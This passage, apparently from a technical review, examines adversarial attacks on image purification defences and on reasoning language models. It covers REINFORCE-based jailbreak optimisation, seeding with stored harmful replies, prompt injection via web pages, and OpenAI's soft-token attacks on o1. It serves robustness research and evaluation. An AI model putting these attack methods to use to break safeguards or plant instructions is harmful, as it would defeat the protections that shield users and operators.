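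Software can also hide gradients. MimicDiffusion generates its purified image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process, so an attack needs second derivatives, which standard software does not compute by default. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) computed them in *DiffBreak*, and accuracy fell from a reported 92.67% to 25.78%, even with a majority vote over 128 purifications.

Purification gave some robustness to a classifier that had none. But when Lee and Kim put purification in front of an adversarially trained classifier, accuracy under attack dropped from 69.03% to 58.24%. Nie and colleagues had reported that the same kind of combination helped.

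### How much protection the noise provides

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, gave the attacker increasing knowledge of the random noise in a version of DiffPure:

| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| No noise values | 47.27% |
| Noise added at the start | 45.41% |
| Noise added during denoising | 35.25% |
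| All of the noise | 16.80% |

Liu and Wei ran a similar test by fixing the seed. Accuracy was 71.9% under plain PGD, 59.3% with EOT and 23.7% with fixed noise, so averaging over draws had not solved the problem. The changes that EOT found had a correlation of only 0.17 with the changes that worked best for a particular draw. Liu and Wei regard EOT as a kind of transfer attack because it attacks the average of many purifications, while the defence uses a single one.

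These drops are much larger than the 21 points that Lucas and colleagues found in their earlier fixed-seed test of DiffPure. They used the defence's published code, so poor gradients probably weakened their attack whether or not the noise was fixed.

Researchers disagree about what the fixed-seed result means. Liu and Wei count only the accuracy that remains with fixed noise as genuine robustness. They attribute it to purification shrinking small differences between images to about a quarter of their size when the noise is held constant. Liu and colleagues argue that the randomness also protects the classifier. They designed a single change to the image to work against 128 noise settings at once, and it raised the loss much less than a change designed for one known setting. If no single change works across most noise settings, an attacker who can't predict the setting has a harder problem,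 however good the gradients are.

Both views fit a simple inequality. For one image, let c(δ, ξ) be 1 if the system labels it correctly after change δ with noise ξ, and 0 otherwise. Then:

average over ξ of [ min over δ of c(δ, ξ) ] ≤ min over δ of [ average over ξ of c(δ, ξ) ]

On the left, the attacker can pick the best change for each draw, while on the right the attacker, like a real one, must use a single change for all draws. Robustness with known noise is therefore a lower bound on the randomised defence's robustness, and accuracy under an ordinary attack is an upper bound. A longer attack by Liu and colleagues, with 200 steps and 20 draws per step, reduced the upper bound to 41.02%. The true value is probably between about 17% and 41%, if the known-noise attack missed few weaknesses.

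That range applies when the attacker gets one try. Kassis and colleagues purified each attacked image ten times and counted the attack as successful if the classifier got any of the ten wrong. DiffPure's accuracy was 17.19% under this rule, even though the attacker did not need to know the noise used in purification. Accuracy was 39.45% when they took a majority vote over the ten instead.

Strong attacks on these defences take a lot of computation. The 200-step attack took Liu and colleagues about seven days on eight graphics cards for 1,024 images of ImageNet size, or about 80 minutes of one card's time per image. Croce and colleagues suggest that a slow defence could have an advantage if it forces the attacker to use even more computation than the defender. But the burden is much smaller for an attacker who needs a single image to work than for someone testing a thousand.

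### Where the comparison with reasoning fails

Liu and colleagues also varied the number of denoising steps, much as later studies vary a thinking budget. Under the same attack, accuracy rose from 21.78% with 5 steps to 47.27% with 100. Accuracy without an attack also rose, from 49.51% to 85.94%, because purifying images in too few steps makes them hard to classify. With 5 steps, accuracy under attack was 44% of accuracy without an attack, compared with 56% at 20 steps and 55% at 100. So most of the apparent gain in robustness came from the system getting better at classifying images in general.

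Despite its many steps, purification makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary images. In the same study, adding DiffPure to a finished classifier lowered its accuracy without an attack from 95.12% to 89.26%. Reasoning models use their extra computation for the task itself, and Zaremba and colleagues point out that it improves their ordinary performance too. If some attacks succeed by exploiting mistakes that a model also makes without an attacker, longer reasoning could make the model more robust by removing those mistakes. Purification had no comparable way to remove a classifier's ordinary mistakes.

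## Following a gradient through sampled text

An attacker can change the prompt to make a bad answer more likely after a given chain of thought, or to make the reasoning model more likely to write chains that end in that answer. An attack that tries only the first method may fail on a model that the second would easily break.

### The two parts of the gradient

Call the attacker's input x, the chain z and the answer the attacker wants y*. In this notation, the earlier sum over possible chains is:

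P(y* | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y* | x, z)

Here p(z | x) is the probability that the model writes chain z, and p(y* | x, z) is the probability that it then gives the answer y*. Both depend on x, so the product rule gives two sums:

∇P(y* | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · ∇p(y* | x, z) + Σ_z p(y* | x, z) · ∇p(z | x)

Text has no gradient in the strict sense, so attackers write each token as a row of 0s with a single 1 and compute a gradient as if the entries could take values in between.

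The first sum is the effect on the answer with the chain held fixed. It is an average over the model's own chains, so an attacker can estimate it by sampling some chains and differentiating the answer's probability after each. The second sum is the effect on which chains the model writes. It isn't an average as it stands, but since ∇p = p · ∇log p, it equals

E_z[ p(y* | x, z) · ∇log p(z | x) ]

So the attacker can estimate this part from samples too. For each sampled chain, the attacker finds the direction that would make the chain more probable and weights that direction by how likely the bad answer is after that chain.

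Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, give the same two-part formula for any random quantity whose distribution depends on the input. They describe a sampled variable as blocking ordinary derivatives along the path from the input to the loss. The term with ∇log p supplies the missing part of the gradient. Statisticians call this term the score-function estimator, and machine-learning researchers often call it REINFORCE.

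A fixed-chain loss, like the one OpenAI used in one of its attacks on o1, keeps only the first part. That can be enough, because the model still conditions on the prompt when it generates its answer, so the attacker's text may change the answer directly, whatever the chain contains.

But the two parts can also have opposite effects. Suppose half of a model's chains comply with a planted instruction and half check it. The bad answer follows 95% of the complying chains and 1% of the checking ones, or 48% overall. If the attacker adds a more insistent sentence and the chains are held fixed, the two figures rise to 97% and 2%, and the average to 49.5%. But the new sentence also makes the model check more often, so only 30% of its new chains comply. The real chance of the bad answer drops to 0.3 × 97% + 0.7 × 2%, or 30.5%. The weaker attack looks stronger under the fixed-chain loss, which makes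 that loss inconsistent in the sense that Tramèr and colleagues warned about.

### Token choice, randomness and length

Athalye and colleagues divided obfuscated gradients into shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients. The first two types apply to reasoning models almost unchanged, but the third needs some adjustment.

Choosing a token shatters the gradient. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes a standard way to express this choice. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The sampler adds a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose "comply" has a logit of 0.2 and draws 0.9, while "refuse" has a logit of 1.0 and draws 0.3. The totals are 1.1 and 1.3, so the sampler picks "refuse". Raising the logit of "comply" by 0.1 doesn't change the choice, so the derivative is zero.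 Raising it by 0.3 changes the token to "comply", and perhaps changes everything the model writes afterwards. Thermometer encoding produced the same pattern of flat stretches and sudden jumps.

*Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) treats the gradient of any sampling operation as 0, and so does ordinary machine-learning software. An attacker who backpropagates through a sampled chain therefore gets only the first part of the gradient, with no warning that the second part is missing.

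Sampling makes the gradient stochastic. Averaging fixed-chain gradients over many chains reduces the noise, but the average still estimates only the first part of the gradient, so taking more samples doesn't correct for the missing part.

The comparison with the image defences is looser when it comes to length. In those defences, gradients vanished or exploded as they passed back through many rounds of computation. In a sampled chain, sampling cuts the path at every token, so a longer chain causes trouble by adding noise and computation instead. The original problem returns if attackers replace each sampled token with a smooth blend of several tokens, as Wichers and colleagues did in an attack on ordinary language models. The derivative then has to pass through every step of the reply, and Schulman and colleagues warn that such derivatives become erratic when small early changes have large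 effects later. Models that reason in continuous vectors have no sampled tokens between steps, and *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) attacks them with ordinary GCG.

### A model with two possible chains

A toy model shows how much a fixed-chain loss can miss. Suppose a model writes only two chains, a compliant one and a checking one, and the attacker's input is a single number x. The chance of the compliant chain follows a logistic curve:

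s(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The bad answer has probability 0.95 after the compliant chain and 0.01 after the checking chain, so its overall probability is

P(x) = 0.95 · s(x) + 0.01 · (1 − s(x)) = 0.01 + 0.94 · s(x)

and the slope is 0.94 · s(x) · (1 − s(x)).

| x | Chance of the compliant chain | Chance of the bad answer | True slope | Fixed-chain slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 2.7% | 0.017 | 0 |
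| 0 | 50.0% | 48.0% | 0.235 | 0 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 93.3% | 0.017 | 0 |

Once the chain is fixed, the probability of the bad answer is either 0.95 or 0.01, whatever x is. The fixed-chain slope is therefore exactly zero, and averaging it over a million chains would still give zero. GCG's exact scoring of candidates doesn't help either, because every candidate then ties. An attack that starts at x = −4 stays there, and the tester records a success rate of 2.7%.

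Suppose a second model writes the compliant chain 1.8% of the time whatever x is. Its chance of a bad answer is 2.7% at every x, so it is robust to this attacker. The fixed-chain attack gives a slope of zero and a success rate of 2.7% for both models, although moving x to 4 would make the first model give a bad answer 93% of the time.

The same toy model can mimic a thinking budget. Suppose all attacks start at x = 0, and longer thinking shifts the curve four units to the right, so that the chance of a compliant chain becomes s(x − 4). A fixed-chain attack stays at x = 0, and its success rate falls from 48% to 2.7%. For an attacker who can raise x by 4, the rate falls from 93.3% to 48%, and for one who can raise it by 8, from 95.0% to 93.3%. The same shift therefore looks like a huge, moderate or negligible gain in robustness, depending on how far the attacker can raise x.

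### Scoring whole replies

To recover the missing part, an attacker can stop specifying the reply in advance and reward whatever the model writes. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues did this for ordinary language models in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*. Their objective is the expected reward of a sampled reply y:

maximise over x:  E[ R(y) ],  with y drawn from P(y | x)

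A second language model acts as judge and gives each reply a harmfulness score R(y) between 0 and 1. If the judge's score equals the probability that the reply is harmful, the objective is simply the chance that the prompt produces a harmful reply. The attacker estimates its gradient, up to a scaling factor, from K replies:

∇E[ R(y) ] ≈ Σᵢ ( R(yᵢ) − bᵢ ) · ∇log P(yᵢ | x)

The baseline bᵢ reduces noise. Subtracting a constant doesn't bias the estimate, because the probabilities of all possible replies always add up to 1, so the average of ∇log P(y | x) is zero. Geisler and colleagues use a leave-one-out baseline, the mean reward of the other replies. If four replies earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the successful one has a baseline of 0 and a weight of +1, while each of the others has a baseline of 1/3 and a weight of −1/3. The search therefore moves towards the successful reply and away from the others.

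REINFORCE is the counterpart of EOT for text. EOT differentiates the outcome of each random draw, which misses any influence of the input on the draws. REINFORCE captures that influence by differentiating the log-probability of the draw. If the prompt did not affect a model's reasoning chains, ∇log p(z | x) would be zero and the second part of the gradient would vanish, leaving the EOT gradient.

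For a reasoning model, the sampled reply would consist of a chain and an answer, and its log-probability would be the sum of the two:

log P(y | x) = log p(z | x) + log p(answer | x, z)

The attacker has to include both terms. In *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (2026), where the attacking model is the one that reasons before it writes, leaving its reasoning chain out of the log-probability biased the gradient and made training unstable.

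### What the REINFORCE attack achieved

At the start of an attack on a well-trained model, nearly every reply is a refusal, and random sampling would give the attacker little to work with. Geisler and colleagues therefore choose most of their samples deliberately. Each step uses up to four replies:

- a seed, usually GCG's fixed phrase of agreement, which the model then continues
- the greedy reply, at temperature zero
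- one random reply, at a temperature of 0.7
- the most likely harmful reply that the search has found so far

They cut off all replies at 128 tokens during the search. GCG then runs as usual, with 512 candidate prompts at each of 500 steps.

The table shows the share of 200 harmful requests for which the judge rated the model's greedy reply as harmful.

| Model | GCG with a fixed phrase | GCG with REINFORCE |
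|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |

Success on Llama 3 roughly doubled. Geisler and colleagues also attacked a version of Llama 3 protected by circuit breakers, a defence that retrains a model so that harmful requests no longer produce the internal activations that lead to harmful replies. With the usual seed, success on all 200 requests rose from 2% to 23%. Their headline figure of 50% isn't directly comparable with the 2%, because it covers only requests on which they had already broken the unprotected Llama 3, and the attack used those harmful replies as seeds. In a cleaner comparison, where both methods used the same opening phrases tailored to Llama 3, the fixed-phrase attack reached 14% and REINFORCE 48%. Even in this comparison, most of the defence's apparent strength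 against GCG came from a badly chosen loss.

It is less clear that the improvement came from a better gradient. On Llama 3, adding the random reply to the fixed phrase barely changed the success rate (35% to 36%). The large gains came when Geisler and colleagues added the stored harmful reply, which took it from 34% to 56%, and then the greedy reply, which took it to 73%. They also tried random substitutions with no gradient, using the REINFORCE objective to pick the best candidate, and this beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin. Random substitutions did worse than either gradient under the same selection rule, so the gradients carried some information. But most of the improvement seems to come from ranking candidates by a better objective, which fits the earlier evidence that gradients add little to attacks on text.

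### When bad answers are rare

None of the models in these experiments wrote a long reasoning chain, but the toy model suggests what might go wrong with one that did. At x = −4, the bad answer has a probability of 2.7%, so four random samples contain at least one bad answer only about 10% of the time. In the other 90%, every reward and baseline is zero, so the estimated gradient is zero too. The attacker needs 26 samples for a better than even chance of seeing at least one bad answer, and 110 for a 95% chance.

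Geisler and colleagues partly remedy this by adding a small constant to the baseline, so that when every reply fails, the search moves away from all of them. This works in the toy model because moving away from the checking chain means moving towards the compliant one. But a real model can refuse or stay on task in many ways, and making one less likely may just make another more likely.

The estimate is also noisy. At x = −4 the true slope is 0.0166, while the estimate from one sample, without a baseline, has a standard deviation of 0.127, nearly eight times the slope. It takes about 235 samples to bring the standard error down to half the slope. Using the average reward as a baseline cuts the variance by only about 5% here, compared with 89% at x = 0, where the model gives the bad answer about half the time. The estimator is therefore least reliable when bad answers are rare, as they are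 in any model that already looks robust.

This changes once the attacker has stored one reply in which the compliant chain led to the bad answer. The attacker can compute that reply's probability, 0.95 · s(x), for any x without sampling. Moving x from −4 to −3.5 raises its log-probability by 0.49, which is easy to see. The same move raises the rate of bad answers from 2.7% to 3.8%, and an attacker using fresh samples would need about 2,200 replies at each setting to separate the two rates by two standard errors.

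That probably explains why good seeds mattered so much against circuit breakers. It also suggests that an attacker might find seeds for a reasoning model among chains that ended badly under a small thinking budget, or among chains from a version with less safety training.

### Longer chains, noisier gradients

The log-probability of a reply is a sum with one term per token, and each term adds noise to the gradient. Schulman and colleagues note that the variance of the score-function estimator grows, often linearly, with the number of sampled variables. In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested this by generating 128 replies to one maths question with Qwen2.5-7B. The squared distance between a reply's gradient and the average gradient grew in proportion to the reply's length.

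If the same holds for attacks on prompts, a 5,000-token chain has about 39 times the variance of a 128-token reply. The attacker would need 39 times as many samples for the same precision, each 39 times as long, or roughly 1,500 times as many generated tokens. This estimate could be too high, because He and colleagues measured gradients with respect to the model's weights, which affect every token directly. A prompt may have less influence on tokens late in a chain, which follow mostly from what the model has already written.

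The training of reasoning models is also good evidence that long chains don't make the estimator useless. Developers use closely related estimators to train these models on replies of several thousand tokens. He et al. reduced the noise by giving longer replies less weight, and on one task their model took 375 training steps to reach the accuracy that a standard method reached in 1,000. But training spreads its updates over many questions and adjusts billions of weights by tiny amounts, while an attacker has one prompt and perhaps twenty tokens to change, and can only replace a token with another, not adjust it slightly.

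Stored replies have a different problem. The toy model has only one compliant chain, so the attack only has to make that chain likelier. If a real model gave each token of a 5,000-token chain a probability of 0.7, the whole chain would have a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁷⁴. Even if the attack made it a trillion times likelier, the model would effectively never write that exact chain. The attack can only work if raising the probability of one compliant chain also raises that of many others like it. Something similar happened with short replies. In one attack that Geisler and colleagues traced step by step, the model's random replies became more harmful although the seed itself never became very likely. Nobody seems to have tested whether this also happens with chains of thousands of tokens.

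### What it would cost

Cutting replies off at 128 tokens keeps the REINFORCE attack's compute manageable, but a reasoning model may not have begun its answer by then, leaving the judge nothing to score, so the sampled replies have to be long. GCG usually runs 500 steps with 512 candidates each, for a total of 256,000 candidate prompts. Scoring each with one fresh 5,000-token generation would take 1.28 billion generated tokens per attack, and one generation per candidate would still give only a poor estimate of how often the bad answer occurs.

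Geisler and colleagues avoid most of this generation. Each step generates at most three new replies, and the attacker then scores the 512 candidates by how probable they make the stored replies. With 5,000-token replies, the attack would generate about 7.5 million tokens in total. The model would still have to process 1.28 billion tokens for every stored reply in use, but computing the probability of existing text is much faster than generating it, because the model can process all the tokens at once.

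Even so, scoring candidates was the slowest part of the attack. A step of ordinary GCG against Llama 3 took 1.3 seconds on an H100 graphics card. A REINFORCE step took 2.6 seconds when replies were short and harmless, and 13.2 seconds when they were long and harmful, including 8.9 seconds of scoring. If the longer time grew in proportion to length, a step with 5,000-token replies would take almost nine minutes, and 500 steps about three days. This is a rough guess that leaves out the extra memory long texts need. Someone who wants to break one prompt on an 8-billion-parameter model could wait three days, but a tester with 200 prompts would need about 600 days on one card for each thinking budget.

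Ri and colleagues found that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of the chain. If this holds, an attack may need less compute. An attacker could train a judge to predict the outcome from that first fifth and reward the model's early reasoning directly, which would require sampling only 1,000 tokens instead of 5,000. This would help less on tasks where the answer often changes later in the chain.

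### Attacks on reasoning models so far

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to estimate a prompt's gradient through the target model's own long sampled chain of thought. The closest attacks all avoid estimating it.

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, trained small models to reason about whether a request is safe and then attacked them with GCG. The attack targeted the text immediately after the marker that opens the reasoning, to make the model write a harmful reply there instead. They called targeting the answer after the reasoning "infeasible" because of the computation required and the size of the search. Their models resisted GCG better than models without reasoning did. But the attack only tried to make the models skip their reasoning, and one that steered the reasoning might have done better.

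Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, applied a policy gradient to a separate attacker model, which they trained by reinforcement learning to write prompts that break a particular target. The only probabilities in the gradient are those of the attacker's tokens. The target's reasoning chain affects only the reward, so a longer chain can make the reward noisier but adds no terms to the gradient. These attackers succeeded close to 100% of the time against five open reasoning models without added defences, from Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-OSS-20B, both at planting instructions and at getting harmful replies. Inputs that break these models therefore exist, and a search can find them without differentiating through the chain. Shah and colleagues did not compare thinking budgets, so their results don't show whether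 longer reasoning would have made the search harder.

*BrainwashedLLM* (2026) inserts harmful reasoning into the target model instead of steering it. The attack uses reinforcement learning to train a small model to write the reasoning, which the larger target then continues to a harmful answer. The attacker needs no gradients from the target and no queries to it while preparing the attack, but must be able to write into the target's chain, which someone who controls only the prompt can't normally do. Success rates came within 16 percentage points of those for attacks that query the target at every step. For these targets, the toy model's assumption that a compliant chain usually leads to a bad answer seems about right.

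The assumption doesn't hold for every model. Shah and colleagues also trained models to have the same internal activations just before replying, whether a request was plain or disguised. These models still tended to refuse when the researchers replaced their chain with a compliant one from the undefended version. In the toy model, the slope is proportional to the gap between 0.95 and 0.01, the chances of a bad answer after each chain. Training that lowers the 0.95 shrinks both the slope and the highest success rate any attacker could achieve, so in that case a flatter gradient would be a sign of real robustness.

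## OpenAI's experiments with o1

The claim that longer reasoning makes models more robust became prominent in January 2025, when Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI published their tests of o1-preview and o1-mini. OpenAI had released both models in September 2024, and much stronger ones have long since replaced them. The researchers varied the reasoning effort they requested, as a developer would to get better answers on ordinary tasks, and did not train the models against the attacks. They sampled several answers to each prompt and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of those answers that met the attacker's goal.

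They plotted this rate against both the compute the model used for reasoning and the attacker's resources, such as the length of the attack text or the number of attempts. The plots therefore show whether more reasoning helps against an attacker of a given strength.

Later work tested other models and attacks. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), Wu, Xiang and colleagues found a similar gain in smaller open-weight models. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) extended the tests to white-box attacks on images. Anthropic has compared newer models with reasoning on and off.

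### Arithmetic with a passage to ignore

In the simplest tasks, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore everything between two tags, where the attacker could write anything except the closing tag. The problems were additions and multiplications of two-digit numbers (some of the paper's captions say four-digit) and harder questions from MATH, a standard set of competition problems. The attacker wanted the model to answer 42, the right answer plus one, or the right answer times seven. Because the prompt included the rule to ignore the tagged text and a program could check the answer, it was clear whether an attack had worked.

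The many-shot attack filled the passage with examples of the model doing what the attacker wants. Longer versions succeeded more often, but at each length the success rate fell towards zero as o1 reasoned for longer. When the goal was to make o1 multiply the answer by seven, the success rate first rose with more reasoning, then fell. Zaremba and colleagues think that o1 needed a certain amount of reasoning to carry out the attacker's instruction. So an attack can fail when the model reasons very briefly because the model is unable to do what the attacker asked, even if it doesn't resist the attack.

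The many-shot attack was fixed, since every model received the same text. The researchers also tested an adaptive attack, using a smaller reasoning model as the attacker. It wrote an attack, received a description of o1's response, and tried again until it succeeded or had made 25 attempts. On the arithmetic tasks, this adaptive attack was also less successful when o1 used more compute.

The plots of the search attack may exaggerate how much extra reasoning protects o1. Their horizontal axis shows the compute o1 used in a run of attempts, and a run ends at the first successful attack. If that figure is the total for the run, a run that succeeds on the second attempt uses only two attempts' worth of compute, while one that never succeeds uses 25. Failed runs would then cluster at the high-compute end even if extra reasoning didn't make o1 more robust. The many-shot results don't have this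 particular problem, because they count each answer separately.

### Planted instructions on web pages

Another task, closer to what AI agents do, gave the model a factual question and a web page that contained the answer, along with planted instructions to output a certain keyword instead. The attacker could strengthen the attack by planting more instructions, but extra reasoning reduced the attack's success rate to zero in most settings.

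In a harder version, o1 read a series of web results, and only the last one contained an attack. With a single planted instruction, the attack succeeded less than 20% of the time even at the smallest amounts of compute, and its success rate approached zero once compute passed a certain point. Increasing the number of instructions to 256 made little difference. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the messages between the last web result and the final answer may have weakened the attack.

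Neither version used gradients, so the main doubt is whether the evaluation was strong enough. The researchers varied the number of planted instructions, but they describe no search for better wording and list stronger injection attacks as future work. Nasr and colleagues showed with other defences that an adaptive search can break a system that fixed injections rarely succeed against.

### Misuse prompts and ambiguous rules

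Longer reasoning did not always help. Some tasks used requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of questions that a model should refuse. The many-shot attack succeeded on these less than 5% of the time. When the researchers rephrased the requests in the past tense, up to 25% of attempts succeeded, and more compute did not clearly reduce this rate. The search attack usually succeeded within a few attempts at every level of compute.

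Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous rules. Many of the requests concern information that also has legitimate uses. Early on, the attacking model usually tried to remove the harmful purpose from the request, and OpenAI's policies may allow an answer to what remains. The grader still compared the answer with the original request and counted the attack as a success. In an example from the appendix, it penalised a reply about how people had plagiarised academic work in the past, although the researchers saw nothing illegal in the reply. A model that applies the rules more carefully will still give an answer that they permit.

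The researchers therefore present their results only as evidence that extra reasoning helps a model apply rules to unfamiliar cases. Responding safely also requires that rules exist, that the model know them, and that it separate instructions from data, but the researchers make no claim about those three conditions.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it for the past-tense requests after seeing the results, and the same data fit a less favourable one. In another test, they combined 60 StrongREJECT requests with 35 known jailbreaks and, for each request, averaged the safety scores of the worst tenth of the responses. These scores improved almost steadily with more compute. So on requests from the same benchmark, longer reasoning helped against a fixed list of attacks but did little against an attacker that could adapt. Weak evaluation would produce this pattern, but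 so would ambiguity in the rules, because only an adaptive attacker can search for gaps in them.

### Human testers

Forty human red-teamers (people who test a model by trying to break it) attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning effort, without knowing which level they faced. They tried to get erotic, extremist or illegal content, or material about self-harm, and continued until they had 20 successful prompts per level. The researchers then tested each level on the 80 prompts that had worked at the other four.

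| Requested effort | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Successful transferred attacks | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Each success took an average of about 11 attempts at the lowest level and 23 at the highest. These averages are rough because there were only 20 successes per level. If every attempt at a level had the same chance of success, the standard error would be about 2.3 attempts at the lowest level and 4.9 at the highest. The doubling is therefore probably real, but there is too little data to distinguish the three middle levels from one another.

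OpenAI tested the five levels on different sets of 80 transferred prompts. The lowest level was tested on prompts that had beaten the four higher levels, and the highest on prompts that had beaten the four lower ones. If prompts that beat a higher level are stronger, this design makes the gap between 36% and 19% larger than it would be on a common set. But the design couldn't create the gap alone, because the prompts would differ in strength only if the levels differed in robustness.

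These figures are some of the best evidence in the study for a real gain in robustness, because the testers adapted their attacks, they used no gradients, and expert judges checked the results. But the gain is a factor of two, much smaller than on the arithmetic tasks, where attack success rates were near zero.

### Soft tokens trained on stored chains

Only one of the text attacks used gradients. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding vector, before processing it. A soft token is a vector that the attacker chooses freely and that need not match any real token. Because the attacker can change it by tiny amounts, gradient descent works on it directly, without GCG's trial substitutions. Ordinary users can't insert such vectors, but OpenAI could. The attack had four steps:

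1. Divide the maths problems into a training set and a test set.
2. Sample o1's responses to the training problems at various levels of compute, and store the reasoning chains.
3. Adjust the soft tokens by gradient descent to make each stored chain, followed by the attacker's answer, more probable.
4. Put the finished soft tokens into the test problems, let o1 write new chains, and count how often it gives the attacker's answer.

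Neither the main text nor the appendix describes any resampling of chains during the third step. For a stored chain z₀ and the attacker's answer y*, the quantity to maximise was

log p(z₀ | x) + log p(y* | x, z₀)

The second term alone is the fixed-chain loss discussed earlier. The first term adds the probability of the chain, so this loss responds to the input's effect on the reasoning. But it only makes the stored chains more likely, whether or not they help the attacker. In the toy model with two chains, training on a stored checking chain would push the attacker's input in the wrong direction.

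In an example in the appendix, o1 was given a factoring problem with one soft token in the prompt. It solved the problem, noted that it should ignore the text between the tags, repeated the correct answer of 259, and then answered 42. Zaremba and colleagues confirm that they had trained the soft token to produce this behaviour. The attack corrupted only the last step, and the training did not search for inputs that make the reasoning itself go wrong.

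### How loose the bound becomes

The attacker really wants to raise P(y* | x), the probability of the bad answer over all the chains o1 might write. The loss for one stored chain is a lower bound on it. Let p(z, y* | x) be the probability that the model writes chain z and then gives answer y*. Then

P(y* | x) = Σ_z p(z, y* | x) ≥ p(z₀, y* | x)

None of the terms in the sum is negative, so the whole sum is at least as large as the term for z₀. Raising that term therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for the attack's success. Dividing one side by the other gives the exact size of the gap:

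log P(y* | x) − log p(z₀, y* | x) = −log p(z₀ | x, y*)

The gap is large when very many other chains could have led to the same answer as z₀, which is always the case for long chains. Suppose a chain has 1,000 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5 nats each, where a nat is the unit of log-probability with natural logarithms. Each token then has a typical probability of 61%, and the whole chain has a probability of e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸. Even if the bad answer always followed this chain, the bound would guarantee a success rate of only about 1 in 10²¹⁷, and the true rate could be anything from that to 100%.

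Half a nat per token is probably somewhat high. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition maths problems. Entropy is the average negative log-probability, in nats, of a token sampled at that point in the text. It was below 0.01 for about half the tokens and above 0.672 for a fifth of them, so the average was at least 0.13. Using 0.13 instead of 0.5 still gives tiny numbers.

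| Chain length | Chain probability at 0.13 nats per token | Chain probability at 0.5 nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | about 10⁻⁶ | about 10⁻²² |
| 1,000 tokens | about 10⁻⁵⁶ | about 10⁻²¹⁷ |
| 5,000 tokens | about 10⁻²⁸² | about 10⁻¹⁰⁸⁶ |

### Why a loose bound can still work

Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, so the gap affects it only if the gap changes with the input. If the stored chain were equally likely for every input, the factor of e⁻⁵⁰⁰ would subtract 500 from the log-probability everywhere and leave the gradient unchanged.

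A stronger argument comes from research on training. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) derives the true gradient of an answer's log-probability when a model reasons first. The derivation assumes that the chain settles whether the answer is right. Without that assumption, the same steps give

∇log P(y* | x) = Σ_z p(z | x, y*) · ∇log p(z, y* | x)

This is an average of one-chain gradients, weighted by how likely each chain is given that the model ended with the attacker's answer. So if an attacker samples a chain that ended in y* under the current input, that chain's gradient is correct on average, even though the bound is as loose as before, with the same factor of e⁻⁵⁰⁰. Whether the gradient is correct therefore depends on where the chain comes from. OpenAI's chains were generated before the optimisation, and the appendix example suggests that they mostly led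 to the right answer rather than the attacker's.

Developers also train models successfully on loose bounds. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, use one that averages over sampled chains:

E_z[ log p(y* | x, z) ] ≤ log P(y* | x)

The bound leaves out the chain's own probability, so it doesn't automatically get looser as chains get longer. The gap between the bound and the true probability depends on how much the probability of y* varies between chains, and it disappears if they all give y* the same probability. Suppose half the chains lead to y* 95% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. The true probability is 48%, and the bound gives 9.7%. Averaging the probabilities from two chains before taking the logarithm raises the bound to 21.6%, and using more chains brings it closer to 48%.

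Tang and colleagues found that training on such bounds worked as well on maths problems as reinforcement learning with checked answers. However, their method samples new chains from the current model at every update, and their gradient includes a term that favours chains that make the desired answer likely. OpenAI's description of its attack includes neither the resampling nor this term.

### How longer chains could weaken the attack

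One possible problem is that the two terms of the loss are poorly balanced. Suppose o1 gives the attacker's answer 0.7% of the time after a stored chain, which is a log-probability of about −5. Making that answer certain would lower the loss by 5 nats. Now suppose the change to the soft token that achieves this also makes each token of the stored chain 1% less likely. That would raise the loss by 1 nat for a chain of 100 tokens, 10 for 1,000 tokens and 50 for 5,000 tokens. The change would therefore lower the total loss for the short chain but raise it for the two longer ones, so optimisation would favour it only for the short chain, although the attacker doesn't care whether o1 reproduces the stored chain.

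The stored chains may also stop resembling the ones o1 writes under attack. In another example in the appendix, the researchers capped the soft token's length. o1 kept returning to the prompt and read a different string between the tags each time, before giving the correct product, 6,192. Zaremba and colleagues comment that these capped tokens seemed unable to preserve the full chain. In step 3, the attack had learned to change the answer after orderly chains, but o1 wrote a very different one in this test. Such differences can build up more over a longer chain.

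Either problem would make attack success fall as the thinking budget grew, even if o1 had become no more robust. A real gain in robustness would have the same effect, since a longer chain also gives a model more chances to notice and correct a mistake. The paper doesn't report how likely the stored chains remained during training, or how well the attack would have done with fresh ones, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

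### Signs of a working gradient attack

With no limit on the vectors, adding more soft tokens quickly brought the soft-token attack's success rate close to 100%. With a limit, more soft tokens or more training steps generally made the attack stronger, and with enough soft tokens it remained quite effective at all the compute levels tested. The unlimited attack therefore succeeded, and success rates rose when the attacker had more freedom, so two of the 2018 warning signs of gradient obfuscation are absent. Gradients clearly gave the attack useful information despite the sampled chain of thought between the prompt and the answer.

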